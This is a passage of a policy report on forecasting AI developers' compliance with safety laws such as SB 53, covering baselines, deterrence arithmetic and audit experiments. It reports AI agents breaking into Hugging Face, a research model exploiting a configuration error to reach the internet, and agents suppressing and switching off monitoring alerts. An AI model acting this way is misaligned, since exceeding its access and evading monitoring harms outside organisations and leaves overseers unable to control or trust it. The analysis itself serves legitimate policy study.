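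Voluntary practices can lapse, however. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If a company has a 15% chance each year of dropping a voluntary practice, the chance that it still follows the practice after three years is 0.85³, or about 61%. A law that only requires what D already does could therefore have almost no effect in its first year but a substantial one by its third.

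A developer's practices may also be improving already. Anthropic assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from early April 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. This was about three months before the company disclosed that its models had taken unauthorised actions. A forecaster who used Anthropic's security in March as the baseline would attribute those engineers' improvements to any law passed that summer.

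Announced plans deserve some weight, but probably less than the company gives them. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new controls to isolate its riskier work from the internet. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A forecaster can therefore estimate separately whether D will carry out a plan and whether the plan will work. Even an unenforceable promise may raise the baseline a little. For example, a company that signed the White House Accord might bring in an outside auditor even without an audit law.

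The baseline should also include laws already in force, so a forecast about a new law in 2027 should assume that SB 53 already binds the company. When laws overlap, each one can look useless. Suppose D reports an incident within 72 hours with probability 0.40 if no state requires it, 0.80 if either New York or Illinois does, and 0.82 if both do. Either law raises the probability by 0.40 on its own, but by only 0.02 if the other is already in force. Repealing both would lower the probability by 0.42, which a legislator could miss by considering each repeal separately.

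Customers and investors are harder to assess, because they may want both tighter security and faster releases. Spending gives some indication of how strong the pressure for security is. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports expert estimates that OpenAI probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, at least four times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. OpenAI evidently had strong reasons besides that fine to find out what had happened, presumably including keeping the trust of customers who run its agents on their own systems. The same customers might put much less pressure on D to publish its results.

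Companies also change before a law takes effect. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, and the governor signed it on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), so developers had almost a year to prepare, including three months after the outcome was certain. Some of the 12 companies that worked on their frameworks in 2025 may have been preparing for SB 53 or for the European rules, in which case their frameworks were not purely voluntary.

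The estimate can change a lot if D acts in anticipation of a law. Suppose D reports 10 incidents in the year before a bill appears, 16 in the year before it takes effect, and 20 in the year after. If the early rise was a response to the bill, the law's full effect is 10 reports a year. If the rise had nothing to do with the bill, the effect is 4. A legislator who is about to vote needs a different baseline, because D has already made the early changes. That baseline is what D would do if the bill now failed, including how much of its preparation it would undo. If D was publishing test results partly to persuade legislators that they didn't need a law, it might stop once the bill failed.

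A company's position on a bill is another clue to what it would do without the law. Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A developer that supports a duty often expects to have to do little more than it already does, although it may also want the law to bind its competitors.

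### The training pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI's response to events in the summer of 2026 is useful evidence for anyone forecasting the effect of a law that would make companies stop training after a serious incident. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, and some smaller runs were still on hold at the start of September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

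Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after it disclosed three incidents in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it also stopped training such models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says some high-risk environments would stay closed until someone had reviewed them manually. OpenAI paused again in September, after its research model got online, and resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October.

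Neither company cited a legal order. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. The baseline chance that these two companies pause some training after a serious incident is therefore well above zero. If that chance, p₀, is 0.7 and a law would raise it to 0.9, the law's effect is 0.2. A forecaster who assumed that companies never stop unless forced would estimate the effect at 0.9, more than four times its actual size. Anthropic's pause is especially informative because it came after the company had withdrawn its pledge, though it covered much less than a halt to all training.

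The baseline depends on which incidents count as serious. If OpenAI had the 80 or more losses of control that California's complaint alleges, and paused training only twice, it paused after a small fraction of them. Most of the 80 may have been minor, but the baseline would be far lower for a law that required a pause after every loss of control than for one that required a pause only after a break-in at another company.

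The companies also decided themselves when to resume. In October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. None of these accounts mentions a company needing an outsider's approval to resume. A measure that kept training on hold until an independent evaluator confirmed the fixes could therefore make much more difference.

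The pauses also don't show what a developer would do with no AI law at all, because SB 53, which makes safety frameworks binding, was in force throughout. OpenAI slowed down partly because Astra might cross a threshold in the company's framework, so the risk of breaking state law may have played some part. But OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, which suggests that legal duty wasn't the only reason. The pauses are therefore good evidence of what developers would do without a further law on top of SB 53, but weaker evidence of what they would do if Congress removed SB 53.

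### From evidence to a number

One way to combine all this is to forecast what D will do under several scenarios. Suppose D already publishes the full results of its safety tests, although current law requires only summaries, and a bill would make full publication compulsory. The outcome to forecast is whether D publishes full results for every major model in 2027 and 2028. The numbers in this example are invented.

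| What happens to D | Chance | Success without the bill | Success with the bill | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little changes | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Competition leads D to cut back | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| An incident leads D to do more | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

Each overall figure is an average across the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, so p₀ is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.76. The scenario probabilities are the same with and without the bill because the bill causes neither the competition nor the incident.

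Almost all of the bill's effect comes from the scenario in which D changes its mind, which has a 30% chance. A forecaster who looked only at D's present conduct would put the effect at 0.04. The table also makes disagreements easier to find. Suppose two people agree on every success rate, but one thinks there is a 10% chance that competition will make D cut back and the other thinks there is a 50% chance. They disagree about the company's future, and more research on the bill's wording won't settle that.

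### Choosing the alternative

"Without the measure" can describe more than one future. Holland argues that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, so a forecaster has to name the alternative. The example below compares the same bill with three alternatives.

| Alternative to the bill | Chance that D publishes full results | Effect of the bill by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule, and current state laws remain | 0.76 | 0.17 |
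| A weaker rule that requires a longer summary | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Congress overrides state laws and requires no publication | 0.66 | 0.27 |

Each of the three effects is the correct answer to a different question. Opponents of a bill tend to compare it with the weaker rule they would accept, while supporters tend to compare it with no rule. The two sides can therefore disagree about the bill's effect even when they agree about what D would do in each case.

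A forecast for SB 53 could compare the law with no specific rule or with an earlier version of the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the governor stressed the absence of a comprehensive federal framework when he signed the law. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) adds that Congress had failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. The realistic alternative in September 2025 was therefore probably no specific rule. The earlier version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The law as passed is weaker than that version, but a forecast ending in 2029 would find little difference between them apart from any preparation for the audits.

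For someone deciding how to vote, the useful alternative is what is likely to happen if the bill fails. If that is uncertain, the baseline is an average across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With a 70% chance of no new rule and a 30% chance of the weaker rule, p₀ is 0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.80, or about 0.77, and the bill's effect is about 0.16.

Federal preemption can occur whether or not the state passes this bill. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Congress overrides state laws. The bill would do nothing if that happened, so its expected effect compared with no new rule falls from 0.17 to 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.14. The figure of 0.27 in the table is relevant to members of Congress, who can choose whether to override the states.

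A state law's effect also depends on what federal law requires. Lori Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place, so their effect would be whatever they added to the federal minimum. SB 53 already allows for something similar in incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter, and a developer can then comply with that rule instead. If that happened, SB 53's reporting duty would have almost no effect beyond that of the federal rule, even if companies reported every incident on time.

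## Predicting how the developer will respond

A measure's chance of success depends heavily on how the developer responds, and a company can do much more than obey or disobey. Company D, for example, could respond in many ways to the law in the earlier example, which requires independent tests of whether its new models can help people make biological weapons.

| Response | What D would do | Early sign of it |
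|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Give the evaluator enough time and access, and fix the flaws found | Release dates move after bad results |
| Paper compliance | Allow two days of testing, file the report and release on schedule | Tests get shorter as models get more capable |
| Narrow reading of scope | Call the next model an update of an old one, so that no test is due | Version numbers stop changing |
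| Withdrawal | Keep the model out of the places where the law applies | Release lists with countries missing |
| Lobbying | Ask legislators to soften the duty, or Congress to override it | Letters, filings and testimony |
| Going beyond the duty | Have the evaluator test for cyberattack skills as well | Published results that no rule required |

These responses can overlap, and lobbying usually accompanies one of the others. For example, OpenAI opposed SB 53, had to comply with it from January 2026, and asked the state in August to strengthen it.

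To turn the list into a forecast, estimate the probability of each main response and the measure's chance of success under it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that D complies fully or does more, a 30% chance of paper compliance, a 15% chance of a narrow reading and a 5% chance of withdrawal. Suppose also that the measure has an 80% chance of success under full compliance, 35% under paper compliance, and 30% under the other two, the same as without the law. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.30, or about 57%, so the law adds about 27 percentage points. A forecaster who assumed full compliance would have estimated a gain of 50 points.

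Outsiders have trouble spotting a narrow reading because it looks like an ordinary legal disagreement, and sometimes it is one. Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). SB 53 binds a large developer to its own safety framework, so any loose wording in the framework gives the company room to argue that it complied.

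Companies threaten to leave a market more readily than they leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Meta, however, told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Withholding one product costs much less than leaving a market, so it is the more likely response.

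### The deterrence condition

The simplest way to predict a response is to assume that the company does whatever costs it least. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), and the same reasoning gives a condition for compliance:

C < p × F + L

C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the authorities detect a violation and penalise it, F is the penalty, and L is the other losses the company expects from not complying, such as cancelled contracts or private lawsuits.

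Suppose complying with one of SB 53's duties would cost a developer $5 million, mostly through a delayed release, and a violation has a 30% chance of leading to the maximum fine of $1 million. The expected fine is then $300,000. Better detection would not help much, because even a certain fine would be a fifth of the cost of complying. A forecaster using these figures would predict that the company will break the rule unless it expects a violation to lose it at least $4.7 million in other ways.

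Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If so, the company takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes. But the $1 million maximum penalty applies to each violation, so a developer that hid 20 reportable incidents could face $20 million.

Europe's ceiling on fines, 3% of worldwide turnover, is far higher. The AI Act uses turnover in the previous financial year, and OpenAI's annualised revenue only passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. The ceiling for a fine imposed in 2026 is therefore at most about $600 million, compared with $2.1 billion on turnover of $70 billion. If compliance costs $5 million, a 1% chance of a $600 million fine would be enough to make complying cheaper. Nobody knows how close to the ceiling the European AI Office will go, since its enforcement powers began only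 in August 2026. If it typically fined 5% of the maximum, or $30 million, the chance of a fine would have to be above 17% for complying to be cheaper.

A more basic defect is that the condition compares compliance only with defiance. Suppose openly ignoring the SB 53 duty would cost the company $10 million in lost business on top of the expected fine. Full compliance, at $5 million, would then be clearly cheaper. But the company could also file a thin document for $500,000, with a 5% chance of a fine and perhaps $1 million in lost business.

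| Choice | Cost of the work | Expected fine | Other losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | $5 million | 0 | 0 | $5 million |
| Paper compliance | $0.5 million | $0.05 million | $1 million | $1.55 million |
| Open defiance | 0 | $0.3 million | $10 million | $10.3 million |

Paper compliance is by far the cheapest option. Raising the maximum fine to $10 million would increase its expected cost to only $2 million, because the fine would still be unlikely. Making thin documents easier to detect would do more. At a 50% chance of a $10 million fine, the expected cost of paper compliance would be $6.5 million, and full compliance would become the cheapest choice.

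### Motives and capacity

Studies of regulated businesses suggest that this arithmetic leaves out important influences on compliance. In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2001), Søren Winter and Peter May studied why Danish farmers complied with environmental rules. They distinguished calculated motives (such as fear of a fine) from normative ones (a sense of duty to obey) and social ones (a wish for other people's approval). Normative and social motives were as influential as calculated ones, and whether farmers knew the rules also mattered a great deal.

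The same categories apply to an AI developer, although the farmers reported their own compliance, which is a weak measure, and a family farm is very different from a company with thousands of staff. A developer's calculated motives are the ones in the table above. Its normative motives depend on who works there and who gets listened to. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, quotes current and former employees who see a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Some people close to the work evidently care about safety for its own sake. A forecaster most needs to find out whether they can delay a release.

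Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton compared 14 pulp and paper mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in *Shades of Green* (2003). Regulation had pushed all the mills to cut pollution substantially. But when some mills went further than others under similar rules, pressure from local communities and managers' attitudes explained more of the difference than regulation did. Markets limited how far mills would go, and they rarely bought the most expensive technology until a rule required it.

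This is a reason to use the rule to forecast the minimum that all companies will do, and to use what is known about the particular company to forecast what it will do beyond that. With AI, however, pressure from the community will often be missing. People who live near a pulp mill can smell it and complain to the manager, but the people harmed by an escaped AI agent may be on another continent and may not know which company it came from, so the pressure would have to come from customers and employees.

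Capacity also matters, because a company can't comply with a duty that it doesn't know how to carry out. The largest AI developers have the money to comply but may lack the technical control. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The Associated Press reports that, by the state's account, OpenAI said in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A fine for late reporting can't make the company report an incident on time if it hasn't noticed the incident, and SB 53's 15 days run only from discovery. A higher fine might persuade the company to invest in monitoring, but it could also give it a reason to avoid discovering incidents.

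When a forecaster expects a measure to fail, it helps to say whether the developer will be unwilling or unable to comply. Larger penalties address unwillingness, while inability calls for more time, better tools or a duty to monitor.

### Competition

The cost of complying also depends on what rivals do. Suppose a rule requires a safety test that delays D's release by a month. D loses $40 million if its rival E delays too, but $200 million if E goes ahead, because customers switch. Breaking the rule would cost D $100 million in expected fines and other losses.

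D complies if it is confident that E will, since compliance would then cost 40 and refusal 100, and refuses if it is confident that E won't. If D is unsure, its expected cost of compliance is 40q + 200(1 − q), or 200 − 160q, where q is the chance that E complies. This falls below 100 only when q is above 0.625. If E reasons in the same way, the same law can lead both companies to comply or both to evade it. Early enforcement against one of them could decide which happens by changing what the other expects.

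Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for dropping its pledge to pause training. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

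The argument is coherent, but a company that simply wanted to keep going would also make it. Whether the motive is competition or a wish to keep going, a forecaster should expect Anthropic to be reluctant to make a large sacrifice alone. The motive matters more if a law imposes the same pause on every developer. A company that changed its pledge because of competition should then support the law and comply, while one that wanted to keep going should resist it.

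The same reasoning applies to an order that binds only one company. If a judge makes OpenAI test its models more slowly while Google and Anthropic go on as before, OpenAI has a strong incentive to read the order narrowly and to ask legislators to impose similar duties on its rivals. OpenAI already called for safety standards "for the entire industry" in its statement about California's suit, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

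### How companies have treated earlier promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and publishing safety information. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 signatories. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

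OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Meta scored 66.7%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. xAI was not a signatory. The published paper gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, but the company scores it lists average 52.5%.

These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero on that measure, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about security can be sensible. Undisclosed protections may partly explain the worst result, an average of 17% on protecting weights. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual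 exploitation.

The scores also don't measure what the pledges changed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done so anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models. A forecaster who wants to know whether D will carry out an unprofitable duty learns more from indicators like government information sharing than from a company's total score.

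A developer can also avoid breaking its promises by rewriting them. This matters particularly under SB 53, because a developer that weakens its safety framework lowers its own legal duty. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks. For each important change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it.

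Companies often leave material changes out of their published accounts of framework revisions. In the eight revisions with such an account, the company failed to identify 64% of the material changes under a strict standard, which requires the account to name the commitment or its type and state the direction of the change. The figure was 30% under a lenient standard, which requires only a mention of the type of commitment. Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The revisions also added 173 new commitments, and when those are counted, such changes make up about 48% of all material changes.

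The companies differed in ways that a forecaster can use:

| Company and revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Not identified (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

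Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, which is more than any law required. It did not do so for its largest revision, which dropped the pause pledge. The company explained at length why it was loosening commitments to act alone, but according to Zhu it never mentioned removing a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI made its earlier promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" discretionary and did not mention this in its 12-item list of changes.

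These numbers warrant caution. Zhu worked alone, wrote the coding rules and used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding. No other person coded the changes independently, and the reliability checks also used Claude models, which might make the same mistakes. The models agreed well on whether a change was important and on its direction, but their agreement on how clearly a company had announced it fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The strict figure falls to 49% when counted by section rather than by commitment. Looser wording in a framework also does not prove that the company tests less.

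Zhu's work is still the most direct evidence on paper compliance with SB 53. When a large developer materially changes its framework, the law requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A general explanation can meet that duty without telling readers which promises changed. The share of changed promises that developers' explanations did not identify was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but they show no sign of the improvement its supporters would have hoped for. xAI published no explanation of its June 2026 revision. The statute does not define a material modification, so this omission raises a question for the attorney general but does not establish a violation.

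The same companies differed in their responses to the European Code of Practice, which signatories can use to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, as did Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta signed none, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

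A company that signs accepts a particular description of its duties, which makes it harder for the company to interpret them narrowly later. Meta did not sign and has to show its compliance by other means. A forecaster therefore has to predict both how Meta will interpret the Act and whether it will satisfy that interpretation, so the forecast can go wrong in more ways than one about a signatory.

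### Enforcement as an input

California's suit against OpenAI provides some evidence about p and F in the deterrence condition. The state filed it on 16 November 2026, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, the legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

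Neither claim rests directly on SB 53, and the complaint's caption does not cite it. The act could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff raise a breach of another statute. But a forecaster who studied only SB 53 in June to predict enforcement against OpenAI would have missed the two older, broader laws that the state chose.

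Those laws also carry different penalties. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. But the amount depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to the company's testing. Either could cost far more than a fine under SB 53.

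OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behaviour since July. Its spokesperson told AP that this included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. But the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on the dispute.

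Both accounts could be partly true. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when an incident's importance was uncertain. A company can earn public trust by publishing more than the law requires and still give investigators as little as its lawyers think they can defend, because anything it hands over may become evidence against it. The suit could therefore make OpenAI more careful about deadlines but less forthcoming about anything optional. Rarer or vaguer public disclosures over the next few months would be a sign that it has become less forthcoming.

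The chance of detection differs greatly between incidents. Hugging Face noticed the July attack and told OpenAI about it, so OpenAI could not realistically have hidden it. But Reuters also notes that AI companies have often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. A forecaster might put the chance of detection at 95% for an attack on an alert technology company and at 20% for one on a small organisation with no security staff. If the two were equally common, the average of 57.5% would be a poor estimate for either kind of attack.

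Private plaintiffs add to the pressure. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with Public Citizen and two other nonprofits, uses the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. It seeks court orders rather than fines. If it succeeded, it could bind the main rivals at once, avoiding the competitive problem created by an order against OpenAI alone.

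### How far a record predicts the next response

A developer's past conduct helps predict how it will respond to a new measure, but its overall compliance rate can mislead. Suppose the developer has met 18 of its last 20 duties. It met all 17 that required little effort, such as publishing a policy, but only one of the three that would have delayed a release. If the next measure would also delay a release, the relevant rate is one in three rather than the overall 90%.

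Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate on their own, so a forecaster can combine them with a general estimate, weighted as if it were a chosen number of cases. If half of comparable companies meet burdensome duties, and the forecaster gives that estimate the weight of four cases, a developer that met one of three such duties gets a combined figure of (2 + 1) ÷ (4 + 3), or about 43%. Meeting another burdensome duty would raise the figure to 50%, while meeting another 20 easy ones should hardly change it.

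OpenAI's actual record is similarly mixed. It led the White House scores, which rewarded publication, but the state now accuses it of withholding details from an investigator. Its high scores are decent evidence that it will publish whatever document a new law requires, but little evidence about whether that document will include the awkward facts. The state's allegations would be much better evidence on that if a court upheld them.

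Anthropic's record is harder to extrapolate. It supported SB 53, published marked-up revisions that nobody had required and paused some training last summer, which all suggest it will comply. But it also gave up its most demanding promise when keeping it would have meant stopping while its rivals continued. One explanation is that Anthropic does more than it must when the burden is moderate, but wants its rivals bound too when the burden is heavy. Such patterns are easy to find after the fact, so a forecaster should write down what this one implies about the next measure before relying on it.

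Records also go out of date. Wang and colleagues' evidence stops at the end of 2024, when the companies were much smaller and before SB 53 and the escapes of 2026. New executives, a stock market listing or a court order could each change how a company responds. A forecaster can allow for this by giving old cases less weight, say half for anything more than a year old, and by checking whether the people who made the earlier decisions are still in charge.

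## Evidence on mandatory evaluations and audits

A law that requires testing can fail because the tests miss the problem or because the company doesn't act on the results. Nobody has run an experiment on either failure at an AI developer. Economists have run several at factories and other workplaces, and one traced the effects of an audit rule from the auditor's pay to the pollution in a plant's wastewater.

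### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant picks and pays the auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The written safeguards were strict. An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state could close a plant that filed no audit.

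The low price of audits was an early sign that many auditors were probably skipping measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but the visits and laboratory work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed the audit rules there in four ways:

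- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

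The other plants stayed under the old rules. Late in the second year, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, which made plants look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

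About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution readings were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new rules than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The difference is larger because of a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

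The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is probably because of how the regulator penalized plants. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Only the dirtiest plants had much to fear from an honest report, and they made nearly all of the cuts in pollution. A forecaster who had defined success as more plants within the limit would have recorded a failure, even though pollution fell at the dirtiest plants.

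Because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which is weaker evidence that it helped. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

Repeat readings also deter dishonesty more when an auditor has many clients. Suppose an auditor falsifies reports for ten plants, and engineers check each plant with a probability of 20%. The chance that they check at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If an AI evaluator wrote two dishonest reports a year, the chance of at least one being checked at the same rate would be only 36%. With so few developers and models, a regulator would have to repeat a much larger share of the evaluations to deter dishonesty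 equally well.

### More visits and better-chosen visits

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment that the same team ran in Gujarat alongside the audit reform. The team doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The audit reform hardly raised compliance either, so this result doesn't prove that audits work better than inspections. The random inspections had a weak effect because they were worse targeted than the ones the regulator normally chose. In the team's simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An evaluator at an AI developer may likewise achieve more by choosing which systems to examine than by running an agreed list of tests twice as often.

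Random inspections have reduced injuries in other industries. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not picked. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to a congressional committee, which has the same title.

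The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often make a firm keep fuller logs, so a workplace that has become safer can look more dangerous on paper. An evaluation law could similarly lengthen company D's internal list of flaws even if its systems had become safer.

The comparison firms were not chosen at random, although Levine called the study a randomised trial. The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency drew its sample, so they had to find matching firms themselves. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the paper's causal evidence as moderate.

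The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 hazardous workplaces. Being selected for inspection cut injuries that kept someone off work by 3% over four years. If inspections did nothing, chance would still produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. Inspectors visited about 80% of the selected workplaces, and the estimated reduction at those was 4%. This estimate is probably a little low, since inspectors also visited some of the comparison workplaces later. Even so, a few per cent is a better first guess than 9% for the effect of one more inspection.

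A new evaluation law could have a larger effect than the two studies found, because both measured the effect of an extra visit where every firm already knew an inspector might come. Levine points out that the California study could not measure how the threat of inspection affected workplaces that inspectors did not visit. But at an AI developer that already admits outside evaluators, one more required evaluation is more like the extra visit in these studies.

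### Tests that firms can prepare for

Official car emissions tests follow a standard laboratory procedure, so car makers know in advance what they involve. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the test and fully ran the pollution controls only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception, which researchers at West Virginia University had helped to expose by measuring exhaust emissions on ordinary roads.

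Firms can also exploit a test without such blatant cheating. The economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee found that official carbon emissions figures for cars in Europe improved more than the cars' emissions on the road, so the gap between the two widened.

| Case | Who chose and paid the tester | Conditions of the test | What a bad result could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits, old rules | The plant | Working plant, on known dates | Closure or a fine, but false reports hid many violations |
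| Gujarat audits, new rules | Researchers chose; a central fund paid | The same, plus unannounced repeat readings | Severe penalties, mainly for the dirtiest plants |
| Workplace inspections | The government | Working site, usually without notice | Orders to fix hazards, and fines |
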